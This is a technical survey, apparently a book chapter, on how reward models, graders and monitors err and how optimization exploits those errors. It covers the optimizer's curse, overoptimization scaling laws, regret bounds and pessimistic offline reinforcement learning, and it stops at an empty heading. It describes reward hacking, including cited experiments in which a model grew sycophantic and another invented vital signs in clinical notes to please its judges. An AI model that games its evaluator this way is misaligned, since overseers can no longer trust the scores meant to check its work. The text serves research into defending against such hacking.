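# Designing learned evaluators so that their errors do not pay

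## What learned evaluators do and how optimization finds their errors

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning system that scores behaviour, usually that of another AI system. A reward model gives a chatbot's answer a numerical score for quality. A grader checks finished work, such as a program or a proof, and often returns only "pass" or "fail". A monitor watches what an agent does and flags actions its designers would want to stop. Developers build these systems because training a language model takes far more judgements than people could supply.

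An evaluator's score, called the proxy score, only approximates the true reward, which is what the designers want. A proxy score above the true reward is an overestimate, and one below it is an underestimate. The policy is the system being optimized, which for a language model is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Nobody knows how to build an evaluator without errors, so much research instead tries to build evaluators and use their scores so that the remaining errors give the policy little or nothing to gain.

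Developers optimize a policy against an evaluator in two main ways. With reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. With best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, without changing the weights.

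Either way, the resulting responses follow a different distribution from that of the starting policy, which serves as the reference policy. The usual measure of this difference is KL divergence. For each response sampled from the new distribution, we calculate how many times as probable it is there as under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of one nat means that sampled responses are about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference policy, averaged as a geometric mean.

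### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations. Annotators then compare answers to the same prompt, because choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's proxy score, usually minus a penalty for KL divergence from the fine-tuned model.

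The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to one prompt, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means maximizing the average logarithm of this expression with the preferred answer as A. In practice, engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on batches of comparisons.

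The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the two versions can't be distinguished by any number of comparisons. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. And because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, their choices don't justify ranking a 4 on one prompt above a 3 on another. Anyone who needs a meaningful zero has to define one separately, for example by subtracting the reference policy's average score.

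Comparisons also don't show why an annotator preferred an answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A reward model could explain this one choice equally well by rewarding any of those three qualities. More data rules out some explanations, but not all of them.

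### The optimizer's curse

Even if an evaluator had no such systematic biases and its errors were random, as likely to be too low as too high, optimization would still select the overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 equally good responses, each with a true reward of zero, and its scores have independent, unbiased, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-100 selects the response with the highest score, which averages about 2.5, even though that response is no better than the others. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from Smith and Winkler showing that the average overestimate is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.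 The overestimate keeps growing with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

The general proof compares the winner, which has the highest score, with the truly best option. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so the winner's averages at least zero.

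Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. If one option is far better, it usually wins on merit, and luck plays a smaller part. The effect fades slowly, though. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced simulation results that had understated the disappointment. With three options whose true values lie one noise standard deviation apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 printed in the original paper. Shared errors do less harm. If an evaluator overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Only errors that differ from one response to the next affect which response is selected.

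Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and to combine it with a prior, a belief held in advance about how much the options really differ. If true values are normal with mean m and variance s², and the noise has variance e², the best estimate of an option's true value (its posterior mean) is

m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (score − m)

For the 100 equal responses, s is zero, so the fraction is zero and the formula correctly forecasts a true reward of zero for the winner. If the responses really differ, with s and e both equal to 1, the winning score averages about 3.55. The formula halves this to 1.77, which is also the average of the winner's true reward. The two averages match because the posterior mean is by definition the average true value over all cases with the same scores, and the choice of winner depends only on the scores. The true value of whichever option is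 chosen will therefore average its posterior mean.

The guarantee holds only if the prior matches the world, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. If the analyst believes s is 3 when it is 1, the fraction becomes 0.9 and the forecast for the winner is 3.19. The truth is still 1.77, so four fifths of the original disappointment returns. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) points out that using a very wide prior amounts to taking scores at face value. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on large-scale online experiments, likewise warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are also used for selection.

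If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the forecast but doesn't change which response wins. It can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. With m = 0 and s = 1, a response that scores 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2 and wins. Changing the winner this way requires a noise level for each response, which an ordinary reward model does not output.

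The winner's curse can be large in language-model systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions. The loop scored four rewrites at a time on a small set of test items and kept the best if it beat the current version. They then measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. After a full run with 16 selection items, the loop's own score exceeded the held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. Shrinkage improved the estimates more than the results. In one check with 16 items, it cut the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to within 0.6. But over whole runs, none of the acceptance rules they tried, including a Bayesian one, reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher.

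### True reward rises, then falls

The curse as described so far causes only disappointment. In the example with s = e = 1, picking the top-scoring response still gains 1.77 over picking at random, and drawing more responses increases the gain. Real reward models behave worse than that, as an experiment established four years ago, and later work still builds on its design.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true reward they could measure cheaply, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of a human. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

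The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-N: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. Under the best-of-N curve, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The best-of-N form, chosen using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted a run at N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same progress, so a given number of nats represents different amounts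 of optimization under the two methods.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, the expected true reward rises with the proxy score at a slope of s² / (s² + e²), which is again the shrinkage fraction. When this slope is below 1, the expected true reward rises less than the proxy score, but the slope is never negative. A fall in true reward therefore requires either a different kind of noise or errors that change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model gives them higher scores, and optimization then lengthens answers past the point where the pattern holds. This is their interpretation of β, and they did not test it directly. Their gold model was also a neural network, so the experiment leaves out the errors that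 human annotators make.

More recent studies find the same pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under best-of-N, true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, so either there is a single best N or true reward only rises or only falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines under direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

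*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the achievable gain depends on the amount of comparison data, a question Gao and colleagues had left without a clear answer. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget in nats. The fit was very close, with R² between 97% and 99%. The paper's theory models responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The KL budget limits how hard a policy can select among them, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M of them, and the tighter limit caps the gain. More data raises this cap slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimization and raises the cap by only about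 a tenth.

### Benchmarks and the policies they fail to predict

One possible safeguard is to test reward models first and optimize only against the good ones. The standard test gives the reward model pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and counts how often the good one scores higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) checked what such tests predict. They ran best-of-N, with N up to 1,024, against each of 14 reward models used for mathematics, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They measured the damage as the area between the proxy and true reward curves, divided by the area under the true reward curve.

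Scores on pairs built like those of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, explained between 1% and 3% of the variation in that measure. A reward model could pass by preferring short answers, because the good answers were human solutions averaging 219 tokens and the bad ones came from a wordier model. The best of the 16 test designs that Kim and colleagues tried drew three correct and three incorrect answers from a range of models and gave credit only when correct answers outscored all the incorrect ones. It explained 94% of the variation with one policy and 84% with another. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because fourteen reward models is a small sample and the design was picked from the 16 for its high score.

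Results outside mathematics are similar. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, with equally accurate reward models producing different policies. In the tests of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a low benchmark score gave some warning of a poor policy, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about equally good policies under PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts, and a benchmark score for the reward model alone cannot reveal such a mismatch. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N but can still do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning, because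 reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-N uses only their order.

An accuracy figure counts every error in the test set equally, but a policy under optimization encounters errors in different proportions because optimization pushes it toward high-scoring responses, including ones that no test set contains. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive a bound on the resulting loss that treats overestimates and underestimates very differently. Since any evaluator will still have errors, the designer has to ask which of them a policy can exploit.

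## Why overestimates do more damage than underestimates

Suppose a system has to pick one option from a set, which might contain responses to a prompt or whole policies. Each option x has a true reward r(x) and a proxy score p(x). Call the option with the highest proxy score "chosen", because the system picks it, and the option with the highest true reward "best". The regret is r(best) − r(chosen), the true reward the system loses by relying on the scores. Buckman and colleagues prove an upper limit on it:

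regret ≤ min over x of { [r(best) − r(x)] + [r(x) − p(x)] } + max over x of { p(x) − r(x) }

Inside the minimum, the first bracket is the suboptimality of x and the second is how much the score underestimates x, which is negative if the score is too high. The maximum is the largest overestimate in the set.

The proof is short. Take any option x and split the regret into three pieces:

r(best) − r(chosen) = [r(best) − p(x)] + [p(x) − p(chosen)] + [p(chosen) − r(chosen)]

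The middle piece is never positive, because no option scores higher than the chosen one, so dropping it cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The last piece is the chosen option's overestimate, which can't exceed the largest overestimate in the set. The remaining piece, r(best) − p(x), is the suboptimality of x plus its underestimate. This holds for every x, including the one that makes that sum smallest.

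The asymmetry arises because the damage depends on the smallest underestimate among the good options and the largest overestimate among all options. One good option with a roughly correct score keeps the smallest underestimate small, however much the evaluator underestimates the rest, but a large overestimate of any option can do damage. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't help, because the smallest underestimate grows by exactly as much as the largest overestimate shrinks.

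### A thousand responses

In one example, an evaluator scores 1,000 responses to one prompt. One response is worth 0.8 and the other 999 are worth 0.3. The evaluator scores them all correctly except for one bad response, which it gives 0.9. The system picks that response and gets 0.3 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.5. Yet the average error over the 1,000 responses is only 0.0006, and a check of 100 responses drawn at random would miss the mistake nine times out of ten. The bound is exact here because the largest overestimate, 0.6, and the minimum, −0.1, add up to the loss of 0.5. The minimum is negative because the top score of 0.9 exceeds the best true reward of 0.8.

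If the evaluator instead scores the good response correctly and gives all 999 bad ones zero, the average error is about 0.3, roughly 500 times as large as before, but the regret is zero.

A single underestimate can do as much damage as a single overestimate if it falls on the good response. If the evaluator gives that response 0.2, it ranks below the others and the system again loses 0.5, though a score of 0.4 would have caused no loss. But an overestimate of 0.6 does this damage on any of the 999 other responses, while an underestimate of 0.6 does it only on the good one. If the set had ten good responses, the evaluator would have to underrate all ten to cause the same loss.

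Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have this structure, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data are too limited to establish the value of most policies. An evaluator will therefore overrate some policies by chance, as in the optimizer's curse, and most of those will be bad. The argument isn't a proof, but it suggests that the usual case is close to the worst case.

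Adding options to a set can't lower its largest overestimate and may raise it, but it may also add better options. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports both effects in tests where a learned model ranked candidate policies for simulated robots. When the number of candidates increased from 8 to 32, regret rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a walking task and fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on a running task. The candidate sets overlapped and shared one evaluator, so these results amount to two data points.

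### Low average error, high regret

Training a reward model reduces its average error on the training data. How far that protects a policy depends on coverage, that is, on how well the data represent what the policy does. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

policy's average overestimate ≤ √(C × mean squared error on the data)

C is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data, averaged over the policy's responses. It equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. In the example, suppose the data contain all 1,000 responses equally often and the policy always gives the overrated one. Then C is 1,000, the mean squared error is 0.00036, and the square root of their product is 0.6, which equals the overestimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coefficient of this kind as the amplification factor in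 a bound for language-model training.

Errors shared by every response to a prompt needn't count here. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a regret bound that excludes them by first subtracting the prompt's average score from each response's score.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case where optimization changes the policy gradually. There is one good output with a true reward of 0 and many bad ones with a true reward of −1. A language-model judge gives each bad output a score of γ > 0. The starting policy produces a bad output with probability ε, so the judge's mean squared error on that policy's outputs is ε(1 + γ)², which is small when bad outputs are rare.

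If training reaches the exact optimum for a KL penalty of weight 1/β, it multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales. When 1% of outputs are bad before training (ε = 1%) and the judge scores them 0.5 higher than good ones (γ = 0.5), the judge's mean squared error is only 0.0225. Yet half of the trained policy's outputs are bad at β = 9.2, and 99.6% are bad at β = 20.

Their general theorem limits the regret, now counting the KL penalty as part of the objective, to

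(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's error

The variance is taken over the outputs that experts label. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the policies training might produce to its probability among the labelled outputs. The bound is a poor forecast of regret. In the example at β = 20, with labels drawn from the starting policy, it allows a regret of about 22, while the actual regret is about 1.2. The bound is more useful for deciding which outputs to label. Dandapanthula and colleagues draw these outputs from the policy that the current judge would produce, with extra weight on rarer outputs, and call this envelope sampling.

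One experiment tested the idea on sycophancy. A language model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. Before optimization, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimizing it at β = 4 against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 true labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to answers that were already right. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%. The judge was designed to be sycophantic, so the test demonstrates the mechanism without measuring how common it is.

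Dandapanthula and colleagues' other experiment is closer to practice. A model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, even when the model had invented them. The researchers had the judge's rubric rewritten using eight labelled notes, then trained the model against the revised judge.

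| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Model's ordinary output | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The gain over the untrained model was tiny, so most of the benefit came from avoiding harm. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, provided the quality ratings.

### Rewards that no policy can hack

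Liu and colleagues say that one of the most important open problems in the statistics of human feedback is finding the conditions under which optimizing a proxy stays safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already answered a strict version of that question, namely whether a proxy can be safe no matter what route the optimizer takes.

A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A proxy in an unhackable pair may still give equal scores to policies with different true rewards, because a tie does not reverse their order.

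In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as we can check by going through the eight possible sets of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward.

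But the first proxy is safe only if the robot never randomizes. Suppose one plan is to clean just the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another is to clean the kitchen every day and the attic on a coin flip, for an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1.5. The proxy ranks the first plan higher even though the second has the higher true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because randomizing breaks ties. Suppose the proxy ties policies A and B, but A has the higher true reward. If some policy C has a lower proxy score, we can follow C with a small enough probability and A otherwise. This mixture has a slightly lower proxy score than B but a higher true reward, so the pair is hackable.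 If no policy has a lower proxy score, some policy must have a higher one unless the proxy is constant. Mixing a little of that policy into B gives a higher proxy score than A but a lower true reward, so the pair is again hackable. The same argument covers ties in the true reward.

This version of the proof uses policies that pick a plan at random once and then follow it. Skalse and colleagues also prove the harder case, in which a policy randomizes each action separately, without using the history. The simpler version is enough for a language model that gives one response per prompt, because a mixture of two distributions over responses is also a distribution over responses.

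The result still holds if we keep only policies within some fixed distance of the optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room to adjust the probabilities slightly. But if we consider only a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. We can construct one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward function that reverses some pair of policies. Before any pair reverses, it must tie, and at that point the reward function no longer distinguishes those two policies but hasn't reversed any pair. This construction requires the true reward, which designers don't have.

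The original theorem also left out a condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies. If we represent each policy as a point that records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, the points must not all lie on one line. For example, if the list consists of A, B and a coin flip between them, any proxy that gives A and B the same score must also give the coin flip that score, so it is constant across the list.

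Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a tiny reversal as much as a disastrous one, and a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A behaviour with a low proxy score and an enormous true reward makes a pair hackable, even though optimizing the proxy doesn't favour that behaviour. Their example is that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how much damage to expect. It does rule out a perfectly safe proxy for an unrestricted learner, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the optimization.

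*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart for learned world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Here the reward function is correct, but the predicted consequences contain errors. Any two world models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or all policies are equally good under one of them. This holds over all stochastic policies, and also over just the near-optimal or nearly deterministic ones. This time a finite list of policies gives no general guarantee, as the paper shows with a counterexample.

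The paper recovers some safety by tolerating small reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event). If future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. A reversal can then be larger than about δ/(1 − γ)² in the model or in reality, but not in both. With δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, the tolerated reversal is about 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10, or 1%. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 10 out of 100, or 10%.

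### Errors under policy gradients

Unhackability asks whether an optimizer could go wrong, not whether a particular algorithm would. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which adjust the weights in whatever direction raises the average proxy score fastest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine which errors affect such an algorithm. In their simplest setting each response y has one adjustable number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training the logit changes at the rate

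π(y) × (p(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the current probability of y and the average is over the policy's current responses. A high score therefore has little effect on a response that the policy almost never gives.

Some errors are harmless. Training makes a response less likely if it scores below the current average, so how far below rarely matters, unless it was the best response. Errors on very improbable responses also hardly matter, but this holds for fewer responses as training continues. In the proof, the probability below which a response can be ignored shrinks exponentially with training time. In the clinical experiment, notes with several invented vital signs made up 1.6% of the starting output, which was common enough for errors in scoring them to matter.

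Some errors help, such as underestimating a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 20%, and the remaining probability is spread over many responses worth −1. With correct scores, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about 17 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and the average score approaches 0.8. Progress then stalls because the best response has only a small advantage and an even smaller probability. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above average, so the policy moves directly toward it.

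The same mechanism makes it harmful to give a bad response a mediocre score. If the policy gives that response often, it can get stuck on it even though the best response still has the highest score. The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple kind of policy, but an experiment with a real language model found similar behaviour. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions in which half credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

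They also used this theory to try to build a better test of reward models, called harm-aware accuracy. It does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse responses all score below the policy's average. Across four language models, each trained against 13 reward models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses, as the theory suggests, did not consistently help.

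Which errors matter therefore depends on the optimizer. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 responses and one bad response scored at 0.9, the starting policy gives the good response 1% of the time and the overrated one 0.1%. A full maximizer picks the overrated response and receives a true reward of 0.3. In Shang and colleagues' simplest setting, the good response's logit initially grows about eight times as fast as the overrated one's, so a gradient learner settles on the good response and can receive 0.8 for a long time before the overrated one overtakes it. Best-of-N falls between the two, with a 1.6% chance of drawing the overrated response at N = 16 and a 63% chance at N = 1,000.

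Suppose that score is corrected, but the evaluator now gives 0.7 to a bad response that the policy produces 20% of the time, while the policy produces the good response 0.1% of the time. The maximizer loses nothing, because 0.8 is still the top score. The gradient learner moves toward the bad response and stalls there at 0.3. Designers who expect an exhaustive search need to find the overestimated responses that outscore the best one, however rare they are. Designers who use policy gradient training for a limited time should first check the responses their policy already gives often, because even a moderate overestimate of one of these can hold the policy back.

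## Lower confidence bounds from offline reinforcement learning

One way to stop a policy from exploiting overestimates is to score every option by a low but plausible value. This is called pessimism, and most of its theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy using only a fixed dataset of past actions and their results. For example, a hospital might use its records to find a better treatment policy without experimenting on patients.

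Optimism is workable in ordinary reinforcement learning because an algorithm that overrates an action tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nothing corrects the mistake offline, so an optimistic algorithm confidently chooses actions that the data barely cover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which standard algorithms trained on a static dataset did worse than the policy that had produced the data, even when that policy was a mediocre, half-trained agent.

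Optimizing a language model against a frozen reward model poses the same problem. The annotators' comparisons are the fixed dataset, the policy searches for high-scoring responses, and nobody labels the responses it finds. If each prompt gets one response and one score, the problem is a bandit, the simplest kind of offline problem, in which an action has no effect on later choices.

### Two options

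Suppose option A succeeded in 6,000 of 10,000 trials and option B in all 4 of its trials. B has the higher average, but an option that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row, so about six of every 100 such options would have perfect records.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for independent trials with rewards between 0 and 1. With at least 95% probability, the average of n trials lies within √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)) of the true mean.

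| Option | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.586 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | 0.679 | 0.321 |

A pessimistic system picks A. B would overtake it after 11 straight successes, which give a lower bound of 0.59. As with shrinkage, pessimism changes the choice here only because one option has much less evidence than the other.

As long as the margins hold, no lower bound exceeds the true value. The largest overestimate in Buckman and colleagues' regret bound is then at most zero, so only underestimates can add to the bound. A's average could be one margin too low, and the system subtracts another margin, so A's underestimate is at most two margins, or 0.027. The system's choice will therefore be at most 0.027 worse than A, however many poorly tested options we add to the set. The same calculation for B gives 1.36, which guarantees nothing because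 rewards cannot exceed 1. If B does succeed every time, the system loses 0.4 by choosing A.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to tasks with several steps. At each of H steps, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates a Q-value, the total reward expected from that action and the steps after it. Jin and colleagues measure the error at each step by comparing this estimate with the sum of the true expected reward and the algorithm's own estimated value of the next state.

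They then split the learned policy's suboptimality, the amount by which it falls short of the optimal policy, into a sum of three terms:

- **Spurious correlation** is the total overestimate along the path that the learned policy follows.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the total underestimate along the path that the optimal policy would follow.
- **Optimization error** is the amount by which the optimal policy's actions outscore the learned policy's, along the optimal policy's path.

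With a single step, this is the same split that proves Buckman and colleagues' bound, with x set to the best option.

Spurious correlation is so named because the same dataset determines both the errors and the policy, which makes it an instance of the optimizer's curse. In Jin and colleagues' bandit example, reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate for an action tried N times has a standard deviation of 1/√N. A worthless action tried once can easily get a higher estimate than a good one tried thousands of times.

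Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, removes this term as follows:

1. It constructs a margin Γ(s, a) for each state s and action a. With high probability, every estimate must lie within its margin of the correct value, at all states, actions and steps at once.
2. It subtracts the margin from each estimate. The original estimate was at most Γ too high, so the new one is never too high.
3. This holds everywhere, including wherever the learned policy goes, so the spurious correlation is at most zero.
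4. The algorithm takes the action with the highest reduced estimate, so the optimization error is also at most zero.
5. Only intrinsic uncertainty remains. An estimate that was already Γ too low is now 2Γ too low, and none can be worse than that.

The result is

suboptimality ≤ 2 × the sum over steps of Γ(s, a), averaged over the optimal policy's path

Neither the learned policy nor any other bad policy appears on the right-hand side. When there are finitely many states and each action has a predictable result, Γ for a given state and action is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state. Quadrupling the data along the optimal path therefore roughly halves the bound, and other data don't change it.

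Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage. Earlier guarantees needed all-policy coverage, meaning enough data about everything any candidate policy might do. According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, optimal or not. It can also beat the policy that produced the data, which may have taken bad actions most of the time but good ones often enough to establish their value.

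Jin and colleagues also prove that the remaining term is unavoidable. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on their worst-case bound by more than a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

### Conservative Q-learning

Valid margins are hard to calculate for neural networks. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) builds pessimism into the training loss instead.

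Standard Q-learning trains a network so that its value for an action matches the observed reward plus its own discounted value for the policy's next action. The mismatch is called the Bellman error. If the dataset has no example of that next action, the network may give it far too high a value, and training then copies the error into earlier steps. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty:

loss = α × [average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the dataset's actions] + ½ × average squared Bellman error

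Minimizing the policy's average value lowers the values of actions the policy favours, while subtracting the dataset's average value raises the values of actions in the dataset. The Bellman error ties these values to the observed rewards, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

In a one-step problem, we can find the minimum by setting the derivative to zero. If π(a) is the policy's probability of taking action a and D(a) is the action's share of the dataset, then

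Q(a) = average observed reward − α × (π(a)/D(a) − 1)

Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, the policy takes each half the time, and α is 0.1. B's score falls by 0.4, but A's rises by 0.04, so A is overestimated if its observed average was accurate. The policy's average score still falls by 0.18, because the policy takes B as often as A. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) points out that, in general, the average falls by α times the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the data. That divergence is never negative, so the loss can keep a policy's estimated value below its true value without doing so for every action.

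Leaving out the upward push gives a lower bound for every action, but a looser one. Kumar and colleagues compared both versions with the common safeguard of training several networks and using their lowest estimate. They subtracted the value each method's policy achieved from the value the method had predicted for it, using three datasets from a simulated one-legged robot.

| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Without the upward push | Lowest of 20 networks |
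|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

The method did best on data from several policies. On a mixture of random and expert data for a walking robot, it scored 91.1 on a scale where about 100 is expert level, and none of the five alternatives exceeded 2.7. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods.

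The guarantee requires an α large enough to outweigh sampling error. The necessary α shrinks as data accumulate. However, it grows without limit as the policy approaches the one that produced the data, because the penalty vanishes there while sampling error remains. The policy must also change slowly during training, since the penalty applies to its current behaviour. Kumar and colleagues prove their results for tables of values, linear models and some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general.

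### Pessimism with preference data

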